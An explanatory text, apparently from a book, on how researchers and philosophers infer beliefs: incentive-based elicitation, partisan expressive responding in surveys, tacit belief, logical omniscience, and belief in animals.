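Suppose the researcher gives Mina £10 and deducts £10 per unit of penalty. If she truthfully reports 0.7, she keeps £9.10 if it rains and £5.10 if it doesn't, which averages £7.90. If she reports 0.5, she keeps £7.50 whatever the weather. The quadratic rule works as intended if she is *risk-neutral*, meaning that she cares only about the average. If she dislikes risk, she may accept a lower average for a safer payment. For example, if her utility is the logarithm of what she keeps, she does best by reporting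 about 0.62. A researcher who took 0.62 as her true belief would think her less confident than she is.

The *binarized scoring rule* avoids this problem in theory by rewarding people with chances of winning a fixed prize. Since the only possible results are winning and not winning, someone who wants the prize should maximize her chance of winning, whether or not she likes risk.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to the binarized rule as the theory predicts. They picked a red or a blue urn at random, told students the probability that it was red, and then asked them to report how likely it was to be red, so the researchers knew the honest answer. When the probability was 0.8, a student who reported 0.8 had a 96% chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 36% chance if it was blue, or 84% overall.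 A student who reported 0.7 had chances of 91% and 51%, or 83% overall.

The researchers told all the students that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. Students who also saw the exact chance of winning for each possible report gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students who did not. The difference came from cases where the correct probability was not 50%, and there the informed students' false reports tended to move towards 50%. One student explained that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn was used.

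Some of the students had probably failed to combine the two chances correctly. When Danz and colleagues gave students a calculator that did this, 32.5% of reports were false, still well above the rate among students who saw no figures. Telling people the details of the ordinary quadratic rule had a similar effect: 39.2% of reports were false, compared with 25.6% when people weren't told the details.

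These distortions can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on competition in which participants estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four. Among participants who did not see the payment details, men put their chance 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among those who saw the details, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant, apparently because the men's reports moved towards the middle.

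Hiding the details would produce more accurate reports, but it would be odd to rely on an incentive that works best when people don't understand it. A review by the same researchers, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concluded that the most popular payment methods discourage truthful reports. Danz and colleagues suggested asking simpler questions. A researcher could ask Mina whether rain is more likely than not, and pay her if she is right. She could not hedge, and would lose much more by answering falsely. But the researcher would learn only whether her credence is above 0.5. That is enough for some purposes, and a researcher who needs a different threshold, such as 0.3, can ask about that instead.

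### When an answer shows loyalty

People can also misreport their beliefs for reasons unrelated to payment. Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In a 1988 survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said that it had fallen, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The Democrats may have believed that unemployment had not fallen, or they may have been unwilling to say something good about Reagan's record. The second would be *expressive responding*, the use of a survey answer to show loyalty or feeling instead of to report a belief.

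If people give partisan answers because they enjoy it, a small payment for accuracy might outweigh the enjoyment. The payment should make little difference if they believe what they say, because they already think their answers are correct.

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments based on this idea. In the first, each correct answer improved a participant's chance of winning a $200 gift card, and the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank by a little over half. In the second, participants could earn between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. Some could also earn a smaller sum by answering "don't know", and for them the gap was about 80% smaller than it was without payment.

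Paying for correct answers cannot discourage partisan guessing, but also paying for "don't know" can. Suppose a Democrat has no idea which of four answers is right, and a correct one pays $1. Any guess earns her 25 cents on average, so she loses nothing by choosing the answer that flatters her party. If "don't know" pays 33 cents, she earns more on average by admitting she doesn't know. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gulf in factual beliefs between the parties "may be more illusory than real".

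Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, found a similar effect in two nationally representative surveys, from 2004 and 2008. Participants answered questions on topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of petrol, with a time limit to stop them from looking up the answers. George W. Bush was president, so errors that made the economy look too good suited Republicans, and errors that made it look too bad generally suited Democrats. Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were errors that suited their own party and 28.1% were errors that suited the other side, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. An offer of $1 or $2 for each correct answer reduced this difference to 6.1 points.

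In the 2008 survey, another group got no money but read a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important. The message worked about as well as the payment. The difference was 9.9 points with neither, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the message. This suggests that many people had been treating factual questions as questions of opinion, and that researchers may be able to correct this without paying them.

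The payment and the message helped mainly among people who knew a lot about politics. Prior and colleagues had expected this, because someone can hold back an inconvenient fact only if she knows it. But they did not claim that everyone whose answer changed had been lying. Some people may have answered sincerely without thinking carefully, because people who do not remember a figure may estimate it on the spot. A Democrat in a hurry might reason that unemployment must be high because a Republican is president. If she has a reason to be careful, she may also remember that her sister found a job quickly.

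### A question with an obvious answer

To separate insincere answers from careless reasoning, researchers can ask a question that an honest person could hardly get wrong. In January 2017, Donald Trump's press secretary claimed that the crowd at Trump's inauguration was the largest ever, although photographs showed a much larger one at Barack Obama's in 2009. Within days, Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults (*This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, 2017).

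Schaffner and Luks showed participants a photograph of each crowd, without saying which was which, and asked half of them which photograph had more people in it. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the wrong one, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of people who had not voted. If about 3% of any group would click the wrong photograph by accident, roughly 12% of Trump voters chose it for some other reason. Schaffner and Luks concluded that these people had recognised the photographs and were showing support for Trump.

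The researchers asked the other half which photograph came from which inauguration. 41% of Trump voters were wrong, compared with 8% of Clinton voters and 21% of non-voters. These answers are much harder to interpret, because a Trump voter who had never seen the pictures might sincerely guess that the bigger crowd was Trump's.

The photograph test detects only people who are willing to deny what they can see. Others might not go that far but still distort an answer about unemployment, so 12% is not an estimate of how common expressive responding is in general. Still, the result shows that some people give survey answers they do not believe. Robert Ross and Neil Levy replicated it some years later with a smaller effect, according to a replication record for Schaffner and Luks's *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018).

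Researchers can also compare answers with official records. In 2020, after Republican politicians had attacked voting by post, Shino, Smith and Uribe asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. A sizeable share of the Republicans who had usually voted by post, according to the records, said they usually voted in person.

### Beliefs that payments and appeals do not shift

Other partisan answers seem to be sincere. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, studied the rumour that Obama is a Muslim, which was popular among Republicans, and the rumour that people in the federal government knew about the attacks of 11 September 2001 in advance, which was popular among Democrats. He ran several experiments to discourage people from endorsing the rumours just to express opposition. None had a significant effect, and he concluded that such expressive responding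 was rare on these questions. Fahey (2022), in *The Big Lie*, encouraged people to think about accuracy before answering questions about fraud in the 2020 election and about COVID-19. This did not reliably reduce false answers and sometimes increased them.

A treatment that fails to change people's answers is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because it may not have been strong enough to move people who did not believe what they said. Even so, it would be a mistake to apply the results on unemployment to every partisan claim. A voter may care little about a figure she half remembers, but may have heard a rumour repeated for years by people she trusts.

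The payment experiments can also misrepresent beliefs, because a participant who wants the money should give the answer the researcher will count as correct, even if she believes a different one. Suppose Carl thinks the government fakes its statistics. He believes unemployment is 12%, but he knows the official figure is 5%. In an ordinary survey, he sincerely says 12%. When a researcher offers him $2 for a correct answer, he says 5% because he expects the researcher to use the official figure. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the payment made him more honest.

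This objection may also apply to the message that Prior and colleagues used. It mentioned that the government gathers a lot of economic statistics, so Carl would have known that they had the government's figures in mind.

The researcher can reduce this problem in two ways. She can ask for the official figure, so that Carl's answer shows what he thinks the government reports, and then ask separately whether he trusts it. Or she can pay him for correct predictions about future events, since he cannot look up the answers. If he expects the official figures to hide a recession, she can ask him to predict something else, such as how many shops in his town will close.

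Another approach is to let people express their feelings in a separate question. David Gal and Derek Rucker described a diner who had terrible food and excellent service. If a questionnaire asks only about the service, she may mark it down to complain about the meal, but if she can rate the food first, she has less reason to. Similarly, Americans often classify political opinions they agree with as facts. *Less Partisan but No More Competent* (2025) reports that they do this less if they can first say whether they agree with the statement. Their answers became less partisan but no more accurate.

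### How large the effect is overall

By early 2026, researchers had published at least 44 American studies of expressive responding, using 52 different treatments. In the control groups, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 19% of the answer scale. The treatments reduced it to about 14%, a drop of roughly a quarter. Payments for correct answers reduced the gap by about a third, while requests for honesty or accuracy had a much smaller effect.

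The effect was clearest for questions about economic conditions, guns and immigration, and weakest for COVID-19. It was no clearer among more educated people, and there was little sign that it was greater among strong partisans. Both results are puzzling, the second because strong partisans should misreport most if people misreport out of loyalty.

Even on the economy, findings from one period may not apply to another. When Trump returned to power after the 2024 election, Republicans and Democrats again described the economy very differently. An experiment by the political scientist Matthew Graham, reported in Dolan (2025), suggests that these differences may have been sincere. An observer who hears a Republican praise the economy under a Republican president should therefore allow for some exaggeration, but should not assume that the speaker secretly thinks it is doing badly.

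### Comparing stated beliefs with moves in a game

Researchers can also check a reported belief against a choice that ought to depend on it. Experimental games are useful for this because the researcher sets the payoffs. Suppose Ines and another player each choose a move without seeing the other's. The table shows how many points Ines would win.

| | Other player chooses Left | Other player chooses Right |
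|---|---|---|
| Ines chooses Top | 10 | 0 |
| Ines chooses Bottom | 2 | 8 |

Ines reports a credence of 0.7 that the other player will choose Left. Given that belief, Top is worth 7 points on average and Bottom is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8, or 3.8, so Top is her *best response* to her stated belief. Bottom would make sense only if her credence in Left were 0.5 or less, so if she chooses it, her move is inconsistent with her report.

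In "Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games" (2008), Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker ran this test with 14 games in which each player had three moves. Participants chose their own moves and stated how likely they thought each of the opponent's moves was. On average, their moves were not the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Someone choosing at random would miss the best response in two thirds of them, so the stated beliefs were related to the moves, but not closely.

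Careless mistakes could explain some of this, but Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker allowed for them in a statistical model and still rejected the hypothesis that participants' moves and reports reflected the same beliefs. Participants seemed to think harder about the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when playing. Ines might choose Bottom because it guarantees her at least 2 points, without thinking much about what the other player wants. When a researcher then asks what the other player will do, she looks at that player's payoffs for the first time and works out that Left is more likely. She reports this belief honestly, but she may not have held it when she chose Bottom.

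How often moves match stated beliefs depends on the game. In ten games that were simpler to analyse, Pedro Rey-Biel (2009) found that about two thirds of participants' moves were best responses to their stated beliefs. A move that doesn't match may also reflect a desire the researcher has left out. If Ines cares about how many points the other player gets, the table above does not show what she wants.

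### When asking changes behaviour

If a question can lead Ines to form a belief, it may also change what she does next. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects of this kind, but other experiments have found larger ones. Several of these used a *public goods game*, in which each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot. The researcher increases the pot and divides it equally among the players, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping her own money.

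Rachel Croson (2000) found that players contributed less if they first had to guess how much the others would contribute. One explanation is that the question made them think about the game strategically and notice that they could gain by holding back. Simon Gächter and Elke Renner (2010) paid players for accurate guesses. This made the guesses more accurate, but these players also tended to contribute more than players who made unpaid guesses or none at all. So asking can change behaviour in either direction, and a researcher can't correct for it with a standard adjustment.

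Questions about a person's own future behaviour can have a similar effect. In a 1980 study, Steven Sherman phoned residents of Bloomington, Indiana, and asked whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting for the American Cancer Society if someone asked them. Almost half predicted that they would. When a caller later made the request, 31% of the people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not. Many of the predictions were too optimistic, but making them brought people's behaviour much closer to what they predicted. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported in 1987 that asking students whether they would vote increased turnout, but a larger experiment by Smith, Gerber and Orlich in 2003 found no such increase.

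A researcher can measure how a question affects behavior by asking it of a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves. She can also wait until people have acted before asking what they believed. This keeps their answers from affecting what they do, but acting may change what they report, as it did for the students who wrote essays against their own opinions and then misremembered what they had thought a week earlier.

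## Deciding which unstated propositions an agent believes

Ines may have had no view about the other player's move until a researcher asked for one. Other beliefs seem to exist before anyone asks about them. Most people would agree at once that wild zebras do not wear overcoats, though they have probably never thought about it. It seems natural to say that they believed it all along. It is hard to find a rule that counts this as a tacit belief without also crediting people with conclusions they have never reached.

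### Three candidate rules

The strictest candidate is a *storage rule*, under which an agent believes only what it has stored in its mind. This is the simplest form of representationalism, and it gives the wrong result for the zebras. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) shows how many other beliefs it would exclude. Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles, fewer than 101, fewer than 102 and so on indefinitely, and no finite mind could store each of these separately. She could also describe the same beer by its brand, price, location and half a dozen other features. Nine features with ten possible values each give a billion descriptions. Storing even 1% of a billion beliefs about her beer would require 10 million representations for one fridge.

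A defender of the storage rule can suppose that the mind stores some information in maps rather than sentences. A map of the solar system that shows eight planets needs no extra entry for "fewer than nine". But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a map cannot easily leave details unspecified. Someone can believe that there are some lakes east of a mountain without any idea of their number or shape, and that belief is hard to draw as a map.

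Most representationalists have preferred a *derivation rule*, on which an agent also believes whatever follows quickly and obviously from what it has stored. If Cynthia has stored that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door, she tacitly believes that there are fewer than five, and that there is beer in the fridge. Hartry Field (1978) and William Lycan (1986) discussed rules of this kind. The rule is imprecise because quickness is a matter of degree, and it is not always clear where the derivation should start. "Zebras do not wear clothes" follows easily from "Wild animals do not wear clothes", but few people have formulated either sentence.

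The derivation rule also attributes too much. A whole number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Yet, as Schwitzgebel says, it seems wrong to claim that most such people believed this before doing the sum.

Conflicting beliefs cause a worse problem. Suppose a man has stored the belief that the chemist shuts at five and, from another occasion, the belief that it does not. From the first belief it follows that either the chemist shuts at five or zebras wear overcoats. The second belief rules out the first option, so it follows that zebras wear overcoats. Any statement can be derived from a contradiction in these two steps, so the rule seems to imply that he believes everything.

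The third candidate is an *assent rule*, on which an agent believes whatever it would agree to if asked. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this rule for the belief that Ronald McDonald was never president. An observer can apply it without knowing what the agent has stored, and it gives the right result for the zebras. It gives the wrong result for 112, because a person who knows the trick with the digits would agree only after doing the sum.

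### Having a belief and being ready to form one

In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished between having a belief that one is not thinking about and being disposed to form a belief. The assent rule counts both as belief. Suppose someone asks Joe whether his fridge is humming. He listens, hears the hum and says yes. A minute earlier he was disposed to form this belief, because the fridge was humming and his hearing is good, but he did not have it yet.

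An observer can look at what the agent has to do before answering. Joe has to listen, and a person asked whether 112 is divisible by three has to add its digits, but nobody has to investigate whether zebras wear overcoats. The observer can also ask whether the proposition could have affected the agent before the question came up. A tourist who saw a zebra in an overcoat would be astonished immediately, but she would probably notice nothing wrong with a sign saying that three children can share 112 sweets equally, even if she knew the digit-sum test. Surprise is only a clue, however, because a loud bang makes people jump even if they had no belief about how quiet the afternoon would be.

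The table compares the three rules on four cases, including the Muscovite who hid his view of Stalin's purges.

| Proposition | Storage rule | Derivation rule | Assent rule | Natural verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is beer in the fridge (Cynthia put it there) | Believes it | Believes it | Believes it | Believes it |
| Zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats | Does not | Probably believes it | Believes it | Believes it |
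| 112 is not divisible by 3 (the agent knows the trick but has not done the sum) | Does not | Believes it | Believes it | Does not, yet |
| The purges are wrong (the Muscovite, if the police ask) | Believes it | Believes it | Does not, since he would deny it | Believes it |

None of the rules matches the last column in every row. The assent rule does better with the Muscovite if it is limited to what he would say when he felt safe, but it still does not work for infants or animals, which do not answer questions.

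Some cases fall between the zebra example and the 112 example. Most people have never considered whether 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, but they can see almost immediately that it does. Harman counts this as something people already believe, though no fixed number of seconds separates recognizing an answer from calculating it.

Schwitzgebel doubts that experiments could help much in distinguishing stored beliefs from derived ones. If someone answers a question about "beer" faster than one about "Lucky Lager", they may have stored the first answer and derived the second, or they may just have read the shorter word faster. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect people to retrieve stored beliefs faster, so they would need to rule out such explanations.

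### Why people leave conclusions undrawn

Suppose that Lena believes two things:

- The town library closes on the first Monday of every month.
- Today is the first Monday of the month.

Suppose a woman learned a rule about when the library closes from a notice last year, and she wrote today's date on a form this morning. It follows from her beliefs that the library is closed today, but she has not put the rule and the date together. She is packing her library books into a bag, which suggests that she expects the library to be open.

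In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) argued that people confuse reasoning, which changes one's beliefs, with proof, which shows what follows from premises. Logic does not require anybody to add every consequence of what she believes. Because the mind is finite, Harman thought it would be irrational to fill it with as many of these consequences as possible. Someone who knows that the library shuts at six gains nothing by also storing that it shuts before seven, before eight and before nine. Harman counted such obvious consequences as implicit beliefs, which do not clutter the mind because they are not stored in it.

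In 1986, Gilbert Harman proposed the principle that people should not clutter their minds with trivialities. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) disputes it. An observer does not need to settle this dispute, because she only has to know that people don't draw most of the consequences of their beliefs, whether or not drawing them would be irrational.

Harman's other reason, which matters more to an observer, is that people who notice an implication of their beliefs sometimes give up one of those beliefs instead of accepting the conclusion. If Lena realised that her beliefs imply the library is closed, she might remember seeing people go in an hour ago and decide that the rule has changed. So an observer who knows both of Lena's premises still cannot be sure what she would conclude.

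Uncertainty also builds up when a conclusion depends on several premises. If Lena's credence is 0.8 in the rule and 0.8 in the date, and she treats the two as independent, her credence that both are true should be only 0.64. For ten independent beliefs at 0.9 each, her credence that all are true should be about 0.35. Harman noted that a sensible person who knows she makes mistakes ought to believe that at least one of her beliefs is false. Her beliefs are then inconsistent, so a rule that credited her with believing all their consequences would credit her with believing every proposition, as it did the man with two beliefs about the chemist.

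### The problem of logical omniscience

Logicians met the same difficulty when they tried to describe belief formally. According to *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026), Jaakko Hintikka first identified it in 1962. The standard model uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things might be. An agent believes a proposition if it is true in every possible world the agent has not ruled out. Two facts matter in Lena's case, so there are four kinds of possible world.

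| World | Today is the first Monday | The library is closed today | Do Lena's beliefs leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | Yes |
| 2 | True | False | No, because of the closing rule |
| 3 | False | True | No, because of the date |
| 4 | False | False | No, because of the date |

Only world 1 is left, and the library is closed in it. So in the model, Lena believes the library is closed, even while she packs her books.

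The same thing happens with any two premises of this form. If B means "the agent believes that", the model guarantees:

(B*p* and B(if *p* then *q*)) implies B*q*

If *p* and "if *p* then *q*" are both true in every world the agent leaves open, then *q* is true in all of them too, so the agent believes *q*. Logical truths hold in every world, so the agent also believes all of them, however complicated they are. This is the problem of *logical omniscience*. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) explains why it matters in computer security. A designer may want to describe an attacker who cannot factor a very large number, but a logically omniscient attacker would know the factors of every number, because they follow from logic and arithmetic.

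### Implicit and explicit belief in logic

Hector Levesque proposed in 1984 that the standard model describes only *implicit belief*, which is everything that follows from what an agent believes. *Explicit belief* is what the agent actively holds to be true, and it needs a different logic. Lena explicitly believes the rule and the date, and she implicitly believes that the library is closed.

Levesque kept explicit belief from including every consequence by replacing possible worlds with *situations*, which can leave a sentence neither true nor false, or make it both. He treated "if today is the first Monday, the library is closed" as "either today is not the first Monday, or the library is closed". In a situation where today both is and is not the first Monday, the first half makes that sentence true even if the library is open. So Lena can explicitly believe both premises without explicitly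 believing the conclusion. This is the right answer, but the reason is odd because it relies on a contradiction about the date, when Lena has simply not thought about the date and the closing rule together.

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, offered an explanation that fits her better. Their paper, which they published in full in 1988, includes a logic in which an agent must be aware of something before it can have explicit beliefs about it:

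explicit belief = implicit belief + awareness

Lena implicitly believes that the library is closed, but she does not explicitly believe it because the idea has not occurred to her. Another logic in the same paper treats an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs, and one cluster may contradict another. The man could then keep his two beliefs about the chemist without believing every proposition.

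The definition depends heavily on what "aware" means. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, found four senses in Fagin and Halpern's work, and they do not all give the same verdict on Lena:

- **She can entertain the proposition.** She has the concepts of a library and of being closed, so in this sense she is aware of it and explicitly believes it.
- **She is consciously attending to it.** She is not, so she does not explicitly believe it.
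- **She has taken it into account in her reasoning.** She has not done this either.
- **She could derive it within a given time.** She probably could if she had a minute to think about her plans, but not if she had only a second.

Attention is too strict a requirement for standing beliefs. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) gives the example of a woman who knows the colour of her phone but is busy reading a cookbook. In the paper's logic, her knowledge of the colour is implicit until somebody mentions the phone. A philosopher who uses "explicit" to mean "stored" would call it explicit throughout.

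Elliott is interested in the ability to entertain a proposition because an agent can't believe what it can't entertain. He imagines a man called Iggy who has never encountered the idea of a kangaroo. Iggy has no beliefs about where kangaroos live, whatever follows from his other beliefs and however well he reasons. Price made a similar point about people who ate vitamins before anyone had the concept of a vitamin.

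### When awareness is not enough

Kubono and Tojo found that Fagin and Halpern's definition still attributes too much knowledge to agents. In their example, two students in a geometry exam have to say whether angle *x* is 30 degrees. Both have learned the three facts about triangles that they need, but one gets stuck halfway because she has temporarily forgotten that an exterior angle equals the sum of the two interior angles not adjacent to it. The answer follows from what she has learned, and the question has made her aware of the proposition that *x* is 30 degrees. She therefore knows the answer explicitly by Fagin and Halpern's definition, although she cannot give it.

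Lena would be in the same position if a neighbour asked her whether the library was closed today and the closing rule had slipped her mind. Kubono and Tojo's remedy is to ask which possibilities the agent can tell apart using only what she is aware of. It works for Lena as follows:

1. In the actual world, the library has the closing rule and is closed today.
2. Lena cannot distinguish this from a world in which there is no such rule and the library happens to be closed today anyway, because the two differ only in something she has forgotten about.
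3. In a world without the rule, nothing she knows would tell her whether the library is closed. So she cannot distinguish that world from one in which there is no rule and the library is open.
4. She therefore cannot rule out that the library is open, and does not explicitly know that it is closed.

The remedy requires the agent to be aware of the premises as well as the conclusion. It does not help with a chess player who knows all the rules but overlooks a checkmate, because her difficulty is the number of moves she would have to search. Kubono and Tojo deliberately exclude such cases.

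*Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (Lorini, 2018) starts with a list of the agent's explicit beliefs and defines implicit belief as whatever follows from that list together with the common ground. The model also covers beliefs about other people's beliefs. Suppose Lena and her brother Omar both explicitly believe that today is the first Monday of the month, Lena explicitly believes that Omar believes this, and it is common ground between them that the library closes on first Mondays. Both then implicitly believe that the library is closed, and Lena implicitly believes that Omar implicitly believes it. They can hold these implicit beliefs without noticing, so either of them may still go to the library.

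Halpern and Pucella compare awareness with three other remedies. A logician can list what the agent believes, as the storage rule does. She can describe a procedure that the agent uses to answer questions and count the agent as believing whatever the procedure confirms, which is close to the assent rule. Or she can allow the agent to consider impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic fail. In the simplest setting, all four remedies can describe the same states of belief, but this is no longer true once the agent has to regard at least one world as possible. The choice therefore depends largely on what the logician wants to model. Under any of these systems, an observer still has to learn what Lena has noticed from Lena's conduct.

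### The program that gets its queen out early

Lena's unnoticed conclusion at least follows from things she has stored. In the 1970s Dennett described a case where the belief doesn't seem to follow from anything stored. The designer of a chess program had told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to spend the game chasing that queen. Yet the program contained no instruction to bring the queen out early and nothing that quickly implied one. The tendency came from many specific strategies working together.

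An interpretationist can accept the designer's remark as it stands, because it predicts the program's moves. A representationalist has a harder choice. If she denies that the program has the belief, she must also deny it of a person who shows the same kind of pattern in behaviour. If she allows it, she has attributed a belief on the basis of behaviour alone, and her position may then collapse into dispositionalism or interpretationism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor replied that a machine's rules of operation may be built into it without being written down anywhere, and that only the contents of its thoughts, such as the position of the pieces, have to be represented.

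Viktor, a club chess player, always brings his queen out early and has never said why. He may believe that it is a good idea, or he may just have a habit of attacking quickly. Someone who has only watched him play cannot tell which. If he also advises beginners to develop the queen first and criticises opponents who keep theirs back, the belief would explain both his moves and his comments, while the habit would explain only his moves. If he instead tells beginners to keep their queens back and is embarrassed when someone points out that he doesn't, he probably has the habit without the belief.

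### Certainties that a life displays

Some patterns in conduct are so general that people rarely think to state them. Moore, who drew attention to the paradox about rain, also claimed to know, for example, that he had two hands and that the earth had existed long before he was born. Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed these claims in notes from the last eighteen months of his life, published in 1969 as *On Certainty*. He thought the claims were certain, but found it odd to say that Moore knew them.

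Wittgenstein wrote that his life showed he was certain there was a chair over there, since he would tell a friend to take it. He did not check that he had two feet before standing up, and he had no reason for not checking. Children learn to fetch books and sit in armchairs without learning that books and armchairs exist. A child who is told that a man climbed a certain mountain years ago does not ask whether the mountain was there at the time, but accepts that along with the story. Wittgenstein compared certainties like these to the hinges of a door, which must stay in place for the door to turn. People can raise and settle doubts only because there are some things they do not doubt.

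Wittgenstein remarked that a person who searches for something in a certain place shows that he believes it is there. This is easily counted as a belief, because the searcher could be wrong, would notice if he were, and would then look somewhere else. It is less clear that people *believe* they have two feet in the same sense, and Wittgenstein did not draw a neat contrast between such certainties and ordinary belief. Danièle Moyal-Sharrock interprets his basic certainties as a practical kind of confidence, more like a skill than an attitude to a proposition, though other interpreters disagree.

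An observer can learn much about what someone believes from what he does when the certainty turns out to be false. Suppose a man has lost a leg. In the first weeks he may know that it is gone, say so to visitors, and still try to stand on it when the doorbell rings, so getting up without checking does not prove that he believes he has two feet. If he had not yet heard about the operation, he would also make plans to go running and be horrified when he looked down.

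### What the tortoise would not infer

Someone might answer these cases by adding more beliefs. Perhaps Viktor tacitly believes a rule about queens, and everyone tacitly believes the rules by which they reason. Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" shows that this cannot be true of every rule. Achilles asks the tortoise to accept three statements about a triangle:

- **A:** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
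- **B:** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z:** The two sides are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z. Achilles points out that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts this as a further premise, C, and still refuses to accept Z. Achilles then gets him to accept D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. However many premises the tortoise accepts, he needs something else to infer Z from them.

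Harman discusses the reply that the tortoise has failed to accept a rule of inference. Accepting the rule here means being disposed to draw the inference, since the tortoise could agree to the words "From A and B, infer Z" and still not infer Z. Harman agrees with this reply but adds that it shows nothing special about logic, because any step from one belief to another, logical or not, requires a disposition to take it.

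An agent's conduct must therefore depend on some dispositions that are not themselves beliefs. A common reply to the examples of the chess program and Wittgenstein's certainties is that they are dispositions of this kind, such as skills or habits. Ryle distinguished knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* something is so. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, but many good cyclists could not say so. If this were a belief, people would need a vast number of beliefs about tiny details of their movements. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing *how* is a kind of knowing *that*, so philosophers have not agreed on how to separate skills from beliefs.

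Carroll's regress proves that some rules must work without being premises, but it cannot settle whether a particular rule is one of them. Viktor might still have a belief about queens, just as a learner driver may follow a rule by reciting it to herself even if an experienced driver can follow it without thinking of it.

### A checklist for attributing an unstated belief

Before attributing an unstated belief that *p*, an observer can ask the following questions:

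1. **Can the agent entertain *p*?** If it lacks the concepts, as Iggy does with kangaroos, it does not believe *p*, however useful it may be to act as if *p* were true.
2. **Could the agent answer without finding anything out?** If it would have to look, listen or calculate first, it is at most ready to form the belief.
3. **If *p* follows from other beliefs, has the agent put them together?** Knowing that Lena has the premises is not enough. The bag of books is evidence that she has not drawn the conclusion.
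4. **Does *p* explain more than one kind of behaviour?** Advice, surprise, plans and criticism of others all support the attribution. A single repeated action may be a habit.
5. **Would the behaviour change if the agent learned that *p* was false?** If it would carry on regardless, as when the man tries to stand on his missing leg, the behaviour is poor evidence of belief.
6. **Would a weaker claim fit the evidence as well?** It may be safer to say that Lena has not realised the library is closed than that she believes it is open, until she sets off with her books.

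A tourist clearly believes that zebras don't wear overcoats. She has the concepts, needs no new information, and would be astonished to see a zebra in one, though she has probably never made a plan that depended on this belief. Whether Viktor holds the belief about his queen depends on the fourth and fifth questions, so the observer should listen to what he tells beginners and see how he plays after losing his queen a few times.

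## Testing for beliefs in infants and animals

An observer can learn what Viktor believes about his queen partly from his advice. A dog gives no advice, so an observer has to infer its beliefs from its behavior.

In "Thoughtless Brutes" (1973), the philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, but swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve. It rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm thought they would be right.

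### Davidson's argument that belief requires language

Davidson, whose method of radical interpretation starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that only creatures with language have beliefs.

Davidson began with the difficulty of saying what the dog believes. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, the dog's barking does not show whether it believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, since it would bark the same way with or without that belief. He also thought that a belief about a tree requires many other beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn. No single one is essential, but without a good number of them an observer has no reason to say that the belief is about a tree.

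These difficulties show only that a believer needs a rich pattern of behaviour, as Davidson accepted. His main argument goes further:

1. To have any beliefs, an agent must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, an agent must understand that what it takes to be true may be false.
3. An agent can acquire this understanding only by communicating in language.
4. So an agent without language has no beliefs.

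Davidson supported step 1 with the example of surprise. If he believes there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty, he is surprised. He held that surprise involves noticing that his belief was wrong, which is a belief about a belief. For step 3, he pointed out that people who talk about the same object can compare their views of it and discover that one of them is mistaken. He admitted that he did not know how to prove that language is the only way to learn this.

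### Replies to Davidson

A common reply is that the dog's belief may be coarser than any English sentence. The dog may not distinguish oaks from maples, and may think of the tree only as something tall that cats climb. The observer says "oak" to tell other people which tree she means, not to describe how the dog thinks of it. Dennett's diner, who wanted beans but no particular number of them, had a similarly coarse desire.

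A coarse belief still has content, because it can be wrong. The dog is mistaken if there is no cat in the tree, however it understands the tree. An observer can estimate how coarse the belief is by changing the situation. If the dog barks just as eagerly up a telegraph pole, its belief is probably not about trees in particular.

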